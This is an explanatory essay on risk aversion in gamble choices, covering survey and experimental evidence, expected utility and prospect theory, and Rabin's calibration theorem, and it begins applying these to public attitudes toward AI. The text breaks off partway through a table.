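# Risk aversion in gamble choices and public attitudes to AI and other transformative technologies

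## The choice between a sure sum and a gamble

Risk aversion is the preference for a sure sum over a gamble that pays the same or more on average. Economists have written about it since the eighteenth century, mostly to explain why people buy insurance and spread their savings. In the summer of 2026 a test of it spread online. On 22 July the polling company YouGov asked British adults whether they would pick "instantly receiving" £50,000 or a coin flip with a 50% chance of winning £1 million. Five days later it asked Americans the same question in dollars. YouGov polled 4,598 Britons and 15,887 Americans, according to Straight Arrow's *The viral ‘$50k or coin-flip for $1M’ question is less about math*. Among the Britons, 73% chose the sure sum, 21% chose the coin flip and 6% could not decide. Among the Americans, the figures were 65%, 25% and 10%.

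The widest split in both countries was between men and women. Powell reports in *Investing versus gambling* that 30% of British men and 13% of British women chose the coin, compared with 32% of American men and 18% of American women. Younger adults chose it more often than older ones: 28% of Britons aged 18 to 24 did, compared with 11% of those over 65. Social grade made a difference of only four points, though Powell cautions that these grades sort people by broad type of occupation and are a poor guide to wealth. The eight-point gap between the two countries is also an imperfect measure of national temperament. The British stakes were somewhat larger, because a pound is worth more than a dollar, and nobody in either country stood to receive any money.

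### Expected value, utility and the risk premium

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each payoff weighted by its probability. For the coin flip, this is 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000, ten times the sure sum. Someone who could repeat the choice a thousand times would do far better with the coin, because wins and losses would average out. But the offer comes only once, so choosing the coin pays either $1,000,000 or nothing.

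Expected value also counts every dollar equally, even though extra dollars become less useful as a person gets richer. Someone who wins $1 million might use the first $50,000 to clear debts and the last $50,000 to buy a nicer car. Economists represent this with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth and usually rises more slowly as wealth grows. Under the standard theory, called expected utility, a person averages the utilities of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and picks the option with the highest average.

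The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent, or how much average payoff the person would give up to avoid the risk. Anyone who prefers $50,000 to the coin flip has a certainty equivalent below $50,000 and so a risk premium above $450,000. The answer does not show how far below $50,000 the certainty equivalent is, since a respondent who would have settled for $500 gives the same answer as one who would have held out for $49,000.

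Part of that large premium arises because the respondent cannot sell the flip. A billionaire would happily pay $400,000 for it, so if a sale were allowed, even a very cautious person should choose the flip and sell it. Risk attitudes matter as much as they do here because the respondent has to bear the risk alone.

### How much wealth it takes to flip the coin

The utility function that economists use most often has a single adjustable number, γ (gamma), the coefficient of relative risk aversion:

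u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), and u(w) = ln w when γ = 1

Here w is wealth, and under this formula an extra dollar is worth w^(−γ). When a person's wealth doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1, three quarters if γ is 2, and seven eighths if γ is 3. If γ is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same at any wealth, and the person is risk neutral, choosing by expected value alone.

Whether such a person takes the $50,000 depends on γ and on w, the wealth they have apart from the offer. With γ = 1 they are indifferent when

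ln(w + 50,000) = ½ ln(w + 1,000,000) + ½ ln w

Doubling both sides and removing the logarithms gives (w + 50,000)² = w(w + 1,000,000). The w² terms cancel, leaving 900,000w = 2,500,000,000, so w is about $2,800. A person with γ = 1 therefore takes the sure sum only if they own less than about $2,800. The threshold rises to about $55,600 with γ = 2 and about $123,000 with γ = 3, where the equation has to be solved numerically. The table lists these thresholds alongside the certainty equivalents for a person who owns $100,000.

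| γ | Certainty equivalent of the flip, with $100,000 of other wealth | Risk premium | Takes the $50,000 if other wealth is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $0 | never takes it |
| 1 | $232,000 | $268,000 | $2,800 |
| 2 | $83,000 | $417,000 | $55,600 |
| 3 | $41,000 | $459,000 | $123,000 |

Thresholds exist because losing the coin flip is so bad for a poor person. Someone with $1,000 who flips and loses still has only $1,000, and under the formula, going from $1,000 to $51,000 is worth more than going from $51,000 to a million. A person with γ below about 0.77 flips the coin even if they own nothing else, so if the formula describes the people who took the money, they all have a γ of at least about 0.77.

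The majority's preference may imply quite an ordinary γ, at least for people with little money. It looks extreme in terms of expected value, because it means giving up nine tenths of the average payoff, which Powell calls "a great deal to pay for certainty". Many Americans do have little money: in the week after the coin-flip question, YouGov (2026) asked 1,609 American adults how easily they could pay an unexpected $1,000 expense, and 22% answered that it would be very difficult and 17% that it would be impossible. A γ of 1 is enough to explain why a good share of those people would take the $50,000, but it probably can't explain the choice of the whole 65%. The median American household had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances, and at that level taking the sure sum requires a γ of about 4.

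The choice therefore depends largely on what counts as wealth, and future earnings are the hardest part to classify. A thirty-year-old who expects to earn $50,000 a year until 65 has future pay worth a little over $1 million today, discounted at 3% a year. If w includes that pay, losing the coin flip no longer looks like ruin, because the loser still has those earnings to come. At a wealth of $1 million, only someone with a γ of about 15 or more prefers the sure $50,000. Economic models commonly use values between about 1 and 4. A person with a γ of 15 would make very strange choices elsewhere in life, such as refusing an even chance of doubling their wealth or losing 5% of it.

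There are arguments for and against counting future earnings as wealth. People rely on them when they take out a mortgage, but these earnings are uncertain, and most people cannot turn them into cash to pay a bill due this week. Respondents may not be thinking about wealth at all. Uri Gneezy, an economist at the University of California San Diego who studies incentives, told Straight Arrow that he thinks of such an offer as income, and compared it to another annual salary. A person who looks at the offer that way, with w close to zero, would refuse the coin flip with a γ of only about 0.8. The same answer is therefore compatible with a γ of 0.8 and a γ of 15, depending on what the respondent counts as wealth. The poll shows that most people are risk averse over sums of this size, but we can't tell how risk averse they are without knowing what they count.

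People do not always follow expected utility. Suppose someone prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. If both probabilities are cut to a quarter of their original values, the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, the same person should still prefer the $3,000 option, because both probabilities have shrunk by the same factor, but many people switch. Economists call this the common ratio effect. In a related pattern, the common consequence effect, people change their choice when the experimenter alters an outcome that both options share. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, studied the two effects together and found regularities that no prominent model can explain. In the coin flip, some of the appeal of the $50,000 may therefore come from its certainty, which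 no value of γ can represent. γ is best treated as a summary of choices, and a value estimated from one kind of choice may not apply to another.

### Three kinds of measure

The YouGov question is a single choice between a sure sum and a gamble. It is quick and almost anyone can understand it, but it only shows whether a person's risk aversion is above or below a threshold that the researcher chooses. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* describes another example, from a survey of about 3,000 Canadians and Americans that Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein ran in late 2023. They offered a sure $1,000 or a coin flip for $2,000. The two options have the same expected value, so anyone with a γ even slightly above 0 should take the sure sum. A person with a γ of 1 and $100,000 in the bank would take the sure $1,000 here but flip YouGov's coin for the million. They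 would look cautious in one survey and like a gambler in the other, even though their risk aversion is the same in both.

The safer option need not be a sure sum. In Cal State Fullerton's *Decision-Making Experiment*, the first item pairs an even chance of $100 or nothing with an even chance of $25 or $35. The average payoffs are $50 and $30, so a person who picks the second gamble gives up $20 of expected value to avoid ending up with nothing. The instructions explain the odds using a bag of 100 tickets, 50 worth $100 and 50 worth nothing. This explanation matters because a respondent who misunderstands the odds can look cautious or bold for reasons unrelated to their attitude to risk.

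A choice list gets more information from each person by changing the choice from row to row. Ohio State's *Eliciting Risk Preferences* demonstrates a version in which one option is always $5 for sure and the other is a chance of $10 that increases with each row. Everybody should prefer the $5 when the chance of $10 is tiny and the gamble when the $10 is nearly certain, so each person should switch somewhere in between. A risk-neutral person switches at 50%, where the expected value of the gamble reaches $5. Someone who switches only at 80% is risk averse, with a γ of about 0.68 by the formula above, applied to the payoffs alone.

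The experimenter draws one row at random and pays the person according to their choice in that row. This gives people a reason to be honest. If someone's true switch point is 80% but they report 30%, and the draw lands on the 50% row, they get an even chance of $10 when they would have preferred the $5. Misreporting can only leave people with options they like less, because it never improves the odds of any gamble.

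Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known choice list in 2002, in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between two options. Option A, the safer one, pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. These amounts are the same in every row, but the probability of the higher payoff in each option rises by ten points a row, from 10% in the first to 100% in the tenth, so only the last row offers sure sums.

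| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | γ at which A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
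| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none |

In row 1, Option B will almost certainly pay ten cents, and only a person who loves risk (a negative γ) would choose it. Option A has the higher expected value in rows 1 to 4 and Option B in rows 5 to 10, so a risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches to B. After that point, each further choice of A gives up more expected value than the last and implies a higher γ. Someone who chooses A in the first six rows and B from row 7 has a γ between 0.41 and 0.68. Most of Holt and Laury's subjects kept choosing A past the risk-neutral point. Row 10 is a choice between $2.00 and $3.85 with no risk, so it checks whether the person has understood the task. Some people choose the $2.00, and others switch back and forth several times, which is inconsistent with any value of γ. The Ohio State design prevents repeated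 switching by having people give only the row where they switch and filling in the choices automatically.

These γ values are calculated as if the few dollars at stake were the person's entire wealth. Including the person's actual wealth in the formula gives implausible results. For example, someone with $50,000 who takes the sure $5 until the chance of winning the gamble reaches 80% would need a γ of nearly 14,000. The usual conclusion is that people judge small gambles separately from the rest of their wealth. A γ from a choice list with small payoffs is therefore not straightforwardly the same quantity as a γ from a question about a million dollars.

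The general risk question mentions neither money nor odds. The best-known wording comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, whose interviewers ask people whether they are "generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or whether they try to avoid taking risks. People answer on a scale from 0 (not at all willing to take risks) to 10 (very willing). YouGov uses a similar scale in its continuous polling of Britons. In that polling, 30% of men and 19% of women place themselves at seven or above, while 22% of men and 33% of women choose three or below. People with more than twice the median income are more likely to score high (31%) than people with less than three quarters of the median (23%).

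The general risk question takes seconds to answer and covers health, work and travel as well as money. But each person decides what "risks" means, so a roofer and an accountant may both answer 5 and mean very different things, and no formula converts a 5 into a value of γ. The three kinds of measure therefore won't necessarily rank the same people in the same order.

### Risk, ambiguity and perception

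All the gambles so far come with stated odds. Economists call this "risk" and use "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why the two need separate names. Suppose one bag holds 50 red tickets and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 tickets in an unknown mix of red and black. Most people offered $100 for drawing a red ticket choose to draw from the first bag, and most choose it again when the $100 is for a black ticket. They are avoiding the unknown odds themselves. No belief about the second bag's mix could explain both choices, because if it holds fewer than 50 red tickets, it must hold more than 50 black ones.

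A group that is more averse to risk can also be less averse to ambiguity. *Attitudes to Uncertainty and Household Decisions* (Delavande, Ganguli and Mengel, 2018) measured both attitudes with paid experiments inside a large representative household survey. Women were more risk averse than men and also more loss averse, meaning that they gave a loss more weight relative to a gain of the same size, but they were less ambiguity averse. If a general timidity explained all three attitudes, women should have been more ambiguity averse too. The results come from a preliminary draft, so the size of the differences deserves some caution. Still, they are a reason not to treat someone's answer to a coin-flip question as a measure of how they feel about uncertainty in general.

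Risk attitude is how much a person dislikes or likes a given spread of outcomes. Risk perception is how dangerous the person believes something to be. The two are easy to confuse because they produce the same behaviour. One person refuses to fly because they cannot bear even a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash, another because they think the chance is one in a thousand. In the notation of expected utility, an option with one good and one bad outcome has the value

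p × u(good) + (1 − p) × u(bad)

and attitude sits in the function u, while perception sits in p and in what the person takes the good and bad outcomes to be. The coin flip fixes p at one half for everyone, which is exactly why it is useful for measuring attitude. (It does so imperfectly. Some respondents may suspect a catch.) Nobody has fixed p for AI.

A high-variance technology is one whose plausible outcomes range from very good to very bad. A stylised case shows how much the distinction matters for such technologies. Suppose a new technology will either double everyone's consumption, with probability p, or halve it. A risk-neutral person accepts it if p is above one third. The threshold rises to one half with γ = 1, two thirds with γ = 2, and four fifths with γ = 3. Suppose Ana has a γ of 1 and thinks the good outcome has a 45% chance, while Ben has a γ of 3 and thinks it has a 75% chance.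 Both oppose the technology, so a pollster who asks only whether they support it gets the same answer from each. But Ana would support it if she came to share Ben's belief, whereas Ben opposes it because 75% is still below his threshold of four fifths.

### Three views of public caution about AI

One view is that wariness of AI is ordinary risk aversion. People who take the $50,000 also prefer the world they know to a technology that might greatly improve it or wreck it, so caution in one choice should predict caution in the other. A rival view is that wariness depends mainly on how people perceive the technology, including how likely they think harm is, how far they trust those in charge, and whether they expect to share in the gains. Someone could then be bold with money and fearful of AI, or the reverse. A third view is about whether the public has good reason to be wary, whatever its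 actual motives. If extra consumption is worth much less to people who are already comfortable, a large gamble on AI can be a bad deal for them even when its expected value is high, and they can reasonably refuse it. These views are compatible, since a person may overestimate the danger and still be right to refuse at the true odds, but they have different implications for persuasion. Better evidence about the odds or more trustworthy institutions should change people's minds if their wariness comes from perception. Risk-averse people may still refuse after accepting a favourable estimate of the odds, and the way to persuade them is to make the bad outcomes less bad.

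## How often people take the sure sum, and why

When real money is at stake, most people give up some expected value to avoid risk, and they give up more as the prizes grow. This pattern changes when the odds are long or a loss is possible, sometimes so much that most people take a bet that loses money on average.

### What happens as the stakes rise

Early experiments on gambling used prizes too small to matter much. In *Attitudes toward Risk*, Binswanger (1980) ran experiments in six villages in a poor, dry part of India, where a research budget could pay out more than a month's wages. Household heads picked one option from a menu, and a coin toss determined their payoff. They received the menu days ahead and could discuss it with relatives and friends, as they would a decision about crops. Payoffs started at around half a rupee and rose to ten and then a hundred times that level. A last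 round, at a thousand times the starting level, was hypothetical.

The table shows the menu at the Rs 50 level, where the top prize of Rs 200 was more than an unskilled labourer's monthly income. The other columns give each option's share of choices at each level in the three villages that played the full sequence (about 118 households).

| Heads / tails (Rs) | Expected value | Rs 0.50 | Rs 5 | Rs 50 | Rs 500, hypothetical |
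|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 45 / 95 | 70 | 8.1% | 8.5% | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| 40 / 120 | 80 | 14.5% | 25.6% | 34.8% | 51.7% |
| 30 / 150 | 90 | 29.3% | 36.8% | 39.8% | 28.8% |
| 10 / 190 | 100 | 21.3% | 12.0% | 6.8% | 0% |
| 0 / 200 | 100 | 16.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| An option with extra risk and no extra average payoff | 80 or 90 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |

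When the stakes were half a rupee, 38% of the villagers' choices went to the two gambles with the highest expected value. That fell to 8.5% at Rs 50, and at Rs 500 only one person chose either of them. The villagers gave up some expected value to reduce risk, but at every level very few took the sure sum, which would have removed the risk altogether.

*Examining Risk Preferences under High Monetary Incentives* (Kachelmeier and Shehata, 1992) used the same idea in China, where participants in the best-paid sessions earned three times their normal monthly income in two hours. *Risk Preferences in China* (Haering and Heinrich, 2017) reports that the 40 participants came from Beijing University and became more risk averse when the payoffs rose tenfold. Each person owned a gamble and named the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenters then drew a price at random and bought the gamble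 at that price if it was higher. This gives a certainty equivalent directly, but people tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay for it, so selling prices probably make them look less risk averse than they are.

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) used their ten-row choice list to avoid buying and selling. They gave it to 212 people at three American universities. About half were undergraduates in the main sessions, and the rest were business students and faculty. Everyone completed the list at its original payoffs of a few dollars, and then again with every payoff multiplied by 20, 50 or 90, for real money, hypothetically or both. To keep earlier winnings from affecting the high-stakes choice, Holt and Laury required people to give up their first-round winnings before they could play for more, and everyone agreed.

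| Payoffs | Option A pays | Option B pays | Safe choices out of 10, real money | Safe choices out of 10, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2.00 or $1.60 | $3.85 or $0.10 | 5.2 | not offered |
| × 20 | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| × 50 | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| × 90 | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

When a few dollars were at stake, two thirds of people made more than four safe choices, the number a risk-neutral person would make. When the payoffs were real and 20 times higher, 81% did. At 90 times the original payoffs, six of the 18 participants kept choosing the safe option until the last row, where the other option paid a certain $346.50. In the row before it, they gave up $136 of expected value to avoid a 10% chance of ending up with $9. The 50× and 90× groups were tiny because the sessions were expensive to run.

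If γ were a fixed trait and w included only the payoffs, multiplying every payoff by the same number would not have changed the row where people switched. Someone who moves from five safe choices to seven has gone from a γ between 0.15 and 0.41 to one between 0.68 and 0.97.

Higher hypothetical stakes had no such effect. People chose much the same way when they imagined playing for $77 as they did for $3.85, but became more cautious when they then played for a real $77. Of the 93 people who did both, 44 were more risk averse with real money and 7 were less. Critics pointed out that the real high-stakes round always came after the others, so practice might have changed people's choices. In a second paper of the same title, published in 2005, Holt and Laury gave separate groups of students one list each. Making real payoffs 20 times higher raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7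 to 6.7, while the same increase in hypothetical payoffs raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7. A representative survey of eight European countries by Meissner, Gassmann and colleagues (2022) also found that real payment and the size of the stakes both affect measured preferences.

Binswanger's villagers predicted their own choices better, but only after some experience. Before they played the Rs 50 game for money, their hypothetical answers were far more scattered than their later real choices. Afterwards the two matched, so Binswanger put some trust in their answers about the Rs 500 game. Most poll respondents have never gambled for sums close to those in the question. If they resemble Holt and Laury's subjects, YouGov's figures understate how many would take a real $50,000.

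### Television prizes and worldwide surveys

Television shows can offer strangers real sums as large as a million, which no university can do. Thierry Post and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American versions of *Deal or No Deal*. A contestant picks one of a set of briefcases holding hidden prizes, up to €5 million in the Dutch version, and opens the others a few at a time. After each round, a "banker" offers a sure sum to stop. Early offers are far below the average of the prizes still in play, and later ones come close to it.

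Contestants were risk averse on the whole, but their caution depended on how the game had gone. Those who had just eliminated the biggest prizes became much more willing to gamble, as did those who had been very lucky. One unlucky Dutch contestant ended up with an even chance of €10 or €10,000. He refused a sure €6,000, which was more than the gamble's expected value, and went home with €10. Expected utility theory has trouble explaining these shifts, because a contestant's earlier luck should not matter when the remaining prizes and the offer are the same. People who apply to appear on a game show may be bolder than other people, but that wouldn't explain why the same contestant's caution varies from round to round.

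The widest evidence comes from the Global Preferences Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018. About 80,000 people in 76 countries answered the general risk question and made a series of hypothetical choices between an even chance of a prize and a sure sum. Falk and colleagues scored each person relative to the world average, so their results show how people and countries compare, but not what share of people worldwide are risk averse.

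Haering and Heinrich report from an earlier version of the survey that risk aversion was higher in countries with longer life expectancy and less inequality, and had no significant relation to income per head. The relation to income is clearer when people gamble for real money. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) tested 2,939 people at universities in 30 countries and found that those in poorer countries were substantially more tolerant of risk, which many economists had not expected. Students in a poor country are an unusual group, so Bluffstone, Dissanayake and colleagues (2016) gave the same kind of task to more than 500 household heads in the Ethiopian highlands and found that they were highly risk tolerant too.

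### When people prefer the gamble

Even at the highest stakes, Kachelmeier and Shehata's subjects asked for well above expected value to give up a small chance of a prize. *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?* (Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2026) maps this pattern in the most detail, with 24,000 valuations from 800 people covering 189 combinations of odds. The simplest comparisons were between a chance of $30 and a sure sum, as in the table.

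| Chance of $30 | Expected value | Average certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.00 | $6.33 | −$3.33 |
| 20% | $6.00 | $7.23 | −$1.23 |
| 30% | $9.00 | $8.14 | $0.86 |
| 40% | $12.00 | $9.51 | $2.49 |
| 50% | $15.00 | $12.74 | $2.26 |
| 60% | $18.00 | $12.49 | $5.51 |
| 70% | $21.00 | $15.50 | $5.50 |
| 80% | $24.00 | $15.86 | $8.14 |
| 90% | $27.00 | $20.77 | $6.23 |

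People valued a 10% chance of winning at more than twice its average payout. At 20% and 30% their valuations were not significantly different from risk neutral, and from 40% upwards they were clearly risk averse. Error may explain some of this, because people who fill in the list carelessly tend to land near the middle, which is too high for an unlikely win and too low for a nearly certain one. When participants valued the same gamble twice, their two answers correlated at only 0.57. But Farres and colleagues found the same main pattern when they repeated the analysis without the 95 people whose answers looked least reliable.

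A second exception appears when the outcomes are losses. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure sum. When they offered the same choice with losses instead of gains, 92% chose the gamble, even though its average loss was larger. These choices were hypothetical, and Holt and Laury's results are a good reason to be wary of that. But conformity or carelessness would not easily produce so large a reversal, and it has become a standard finding about how people treat losses.

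In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2022) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, with real payment. Although the bet loses a dollar on average, 60% accepted it. This was surprising because economists had long believed that most people are loss averse and would refuse such a mixed gamble, which can end in either a gain or a loss. In a very similar survey of 437 University of Pittsburgh students, only 28% accepted. A panel of 87 experts had predicted the students' rate almost exactly (31%) but guessed nearly the same rate for the public (30%).

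Only 39% of the same sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, even though the gamble is worth $7.50 on average. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have refused a good bet in which they could lose nothing and accepted a bad one in which they could lose $12. People who tolerated losses in the survey were also more likely to gamble outside it, so their answers are less likely to be a product of the survey itself. Earlier studies may have missed such people partly because they drew on students, and partly because some never offered a bet with a negative expected value.

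### Rival explanations

The oldest explanation is that extra money is worth less the more you have, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 to solve a puzzle about a coin-tossing game. The game pays €1 if the first head comes on the first toss, €2 if it comes on the second, €4 on the third, and keeps doubling. Each possible number of tosses adds 50 cents to the expected value, and the number has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Yet few people would pay much to play. With γ = 1 and no other wealth, the game is worth exactly €2, because the huge prizes add little expected utility.

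Bernoulli's idea works well for prizes that would change a person's life. But it implies that anyone with a positive γ is averse to risk at all odds, so it cannot explain why the same people overpay for a 10% chance of $30 and underpay for a 90% chance.

Kahneman and Tversky offered a different account, prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, usually what they have now. The theory includes loss aversion, which economists measure with λ (lambda), the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Chapman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 150 studies that puts the average λ at 1.96. Someone with a λ of 2 would refuse a coin flip that could lose them $100 unless it could also win them more than $200.

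Choices that involve only gains, like most of those in the experiments above, are harder to explain by loss aversion. It can affect them only if people already think of the sure sum as theirs. If YouGov's respondents did, the coin flip became an even chance of losing $50,000 or gaining $950,000, and loss aversion would lead them to turn it down only if they weighed losses more than 19 times as heavily as gains (a λ above 19). In any case, about half of the Americans in Chapman and colleagues' surveys had a λ below 1, meaning that they weighed gains more heavily than losses.

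Prospect theory also holds that people act as though small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 19%, a 50% chance 42% and a 90% chance 71%. Multiplying those weights by $30 gives $5.60, $12.60 and $21.40. Farres and colleagues observed averages of $6.33, $12.74 and $20.77 34 years later. The match is close even though the calculation ignores the fact that each extra dollar is worth less to people than the last.

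The fit breaks down when the safer option is also uncertain. For example, Farres and colleagues asked what prize at a 50% chance would be as good as a 25% chance of $30. The answers averaged $11.46, well below the risk-neutral $15. People's caution generally depended much more on the ratio between the two chances (one half in this case) than on whether both were high or both were low. Prospect theory's usual weights predict otherwise. When Farres and colleagues fitted a weighting curve to all 189 combinations, the best curve implied some risk aversion everywhere and no longer predicted the taste for long shots that it was supposed to explain.

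A rival model from McGranaghan and colleagues, called "upside potential", fitted better for 50% of individuals, while probability weighting fitted better for 37%. In the new model, people care about a gamble's expected value and also about the overall chance of winning something multiplied by how attractive the winnings are. A sure $4 may hardly feel like a win, so people can prefer a 10% chance of $30, but a sure $20 already feels like a win and is not worth risking. The result is promising, but the model is new and some of the people who tested it also invented it.

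Anticipated regret is a separate idea, and the clearest case for it comes from a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the amounts in dollars:

| | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
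| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Under expected utility theory, these preferences contradict each other. Once the 89% chance that both options share cancels out, preferring A to B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), while preferring D to C means that it is less.

Regret can explain both choices. A person who picks B and gets nothing knows they gave up a certain million, whereas a person who picks D and gets nothing has less to blame themselves for, because they would probably have got nothing from C as well. The same reasoning suggests that people should be more willing to gamble when they expect to learn how the gamble they turned down would have ended, since they could then regret taking the sure sum too. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found this in experiments in 1996. Andreoni and Sprenger offer another explanation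 of Allais's result, arguing that a direct preference for certainty is the simplest account of how people behave when one option is nearly or completely safe.

The last explanation is that people with tight finances may refuse a gamble because they need money this week and cannot borrow, whatever their taste for risk. Binswanger acknowledged in a footnote that a farmer who is risk neutral about lifetime income can look risk averse in a one-off gamble if no bank will lend to him. An experiment of that kind may not distinguish risk aversion from a lack of credit.

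If tight finances were the main cause, poorer people should be much more cautious than richer ones. There is some evidence of this within countries. Holt and Laury found that risk aversion fell slightly with income, and in Binswanger's villages it fell slightly with wealth, though that effect could easily have been chance. Between countries the pattern is reversed, as with the Ethiopian farmers. In the United States, Chapman and colleagues found that people with fewer assets and recent financial shocks were the most willing to risk a loss. Tight finances probably do matter to someone who is offered $50,000 and has overdue rent, but they don't explain well why business school faculty choose $32 or $40 over a good chance of $77.

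### Why small gambles do not scale up

Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, under expected utility theory, we cannot measure risk aversion with ten-dollar bets and use the result for decisions that affect a whole society. Suppose a person shows what seems like ordinary caution by refusing, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If that person maximizes expected utility, Rabin's calibration theorem proves that they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all.

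The proof's only other assumption is that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. One unit of value here is the value of the last $100 the person owns.

1. Since the person refuses the bet, the next $110 must be worth at most one unit.
2. Suppose they were $110 richer. They would still refuse, so the following $110 is worth no more than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the top part of the first $110 and is worth at most 10/11 of it. So the second $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
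3. The same argument applies to every further $110, each of which is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. Adding them up for ever gives 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11. No gain, however large, is worth more than 11 units.
4. Now take losses. The last $100 is worth one unit and the $100 below it at least one, so losing $200 costs at least 2 units.
5. A person who was $200 poorer would also refuse the bet, so the $100 below that point is worth at least as much as the $110 above it. That $110 is worth at least 1.1 units. The second $200 therefore costs at least 2.2 units, and each later $200 costs at least 10% more than the last.
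6. Losing $1,000 costs at least 2 + 2.2 + 2.42 + 2.66 + 2.93 = 12.2 units, which is more than any gain can be worth.

Someone who refused the small bet at every level of wealth because extra money is worth less the more they have would also turn down a coin flip that cost $1,000 on tails and paid a billion dollars on heads. Almost nobody would turn down that flip, so the falling value of money cannot explain refusing the small bet at every level of wealth.

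Economists disagree about which assumption to drop. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, dispute the assumption that people refuse small bets "at every level of wealth". Experiments show that many people refuse them at their current wealth, but testing the assumption requires changing the same person's wealth and asking again. When they did this in the laboratory with college students, the assumption failed. Andersen, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk*, matched the choices of Danish adults to records of their actual wealth. They conclude that people add a prize to only part of their wealth when they weigh a gamble, which weakens the link between choices on small bets and choices on large ones.

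Rabin favours loss aversion as the explanation. A person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (a λ of 2) refuses to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $1,000 for $3,000, so loss aversion avoids the absurd refusals of large, favourable bets that expected utility theory implies. It can't fully explain the American public's choices, because many people accepted a worse bet than Rabin's. His theorem doesn't apply to them, since it assumes that a person refuses the small bet, and their small-stakes choices would make them look risk-loving at any scale.

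Holt and Laury tried to preserve expected utility by dropping the assumption of constant γ and leaving existing wealth out of the calculation. Their formula has two parameters for risk aversion and fits their data well from a few dollars to several hundred. It implies a γ of about 0.3 at $2, 0.6 at $40 and 1.2 at $180. But it implies a γ above 500 at $1 million, which shows that a good fit to laboratory choices doesn't guarantee a useful formula for stakes thousands of times larger.

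Small-stakes choices cannot simply be scaled up to society-wide gambles, whether or not the calculation includes wealth. Under the standard formula, someone with $50,000 who refuses to risk $100 for $110 must have a γ of about 45, if all $50,000 counts as wealth. With that γ, the person should also refuse the earlier technology that doubles or halves everyone's consumption, unless the chance of halving is below one in ten trillion. No one should infer such a preference from a refused $100 bet. Leaving wealth out gives a modest γ, but this treats the prize as separate from everything else a person lives on, and nobody could treat a halving of their consumption that way.

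## The view that caution about AI is ordinary risk aversion

A risk-aversion coefficient (γ) estimated from small bets does not apply to a choice facing a whole society, but the ranking of people from least to most risk-averse might still hold. If wariness of AI is ordinary risk aversion, the people who are most cautious about betting on a coin flip should also be the most cautious about AI.

### The argument

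On this view, AI widens the range of things that could happen to a person. Their work might become easier and better paid, or it might disappear. Most people would suffer more from a large loss than they would benefit from an equal gain. So if two technologies offer the same average benefit, the one with the wider range of outcomes should get less support, and the most risk-averse people should support it least.

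The table shows certainty equivalents for three imaginary technologies, calculated with the standard formula and written as changes in consumption. Each technology has two equally likely outcomes and raises a person's consumption by 10% on average.

| γ | 20% gain or no change | 40% gain or 20% loss | 60% gain or 40% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10% | +10% | +10% |
| 1 | +9.5% | +5.8% | −2.0% |
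| 2 | +9.1% | +1.8% | −12.7% |
| 3 | +8.6% | −1.8% | −20.5% |

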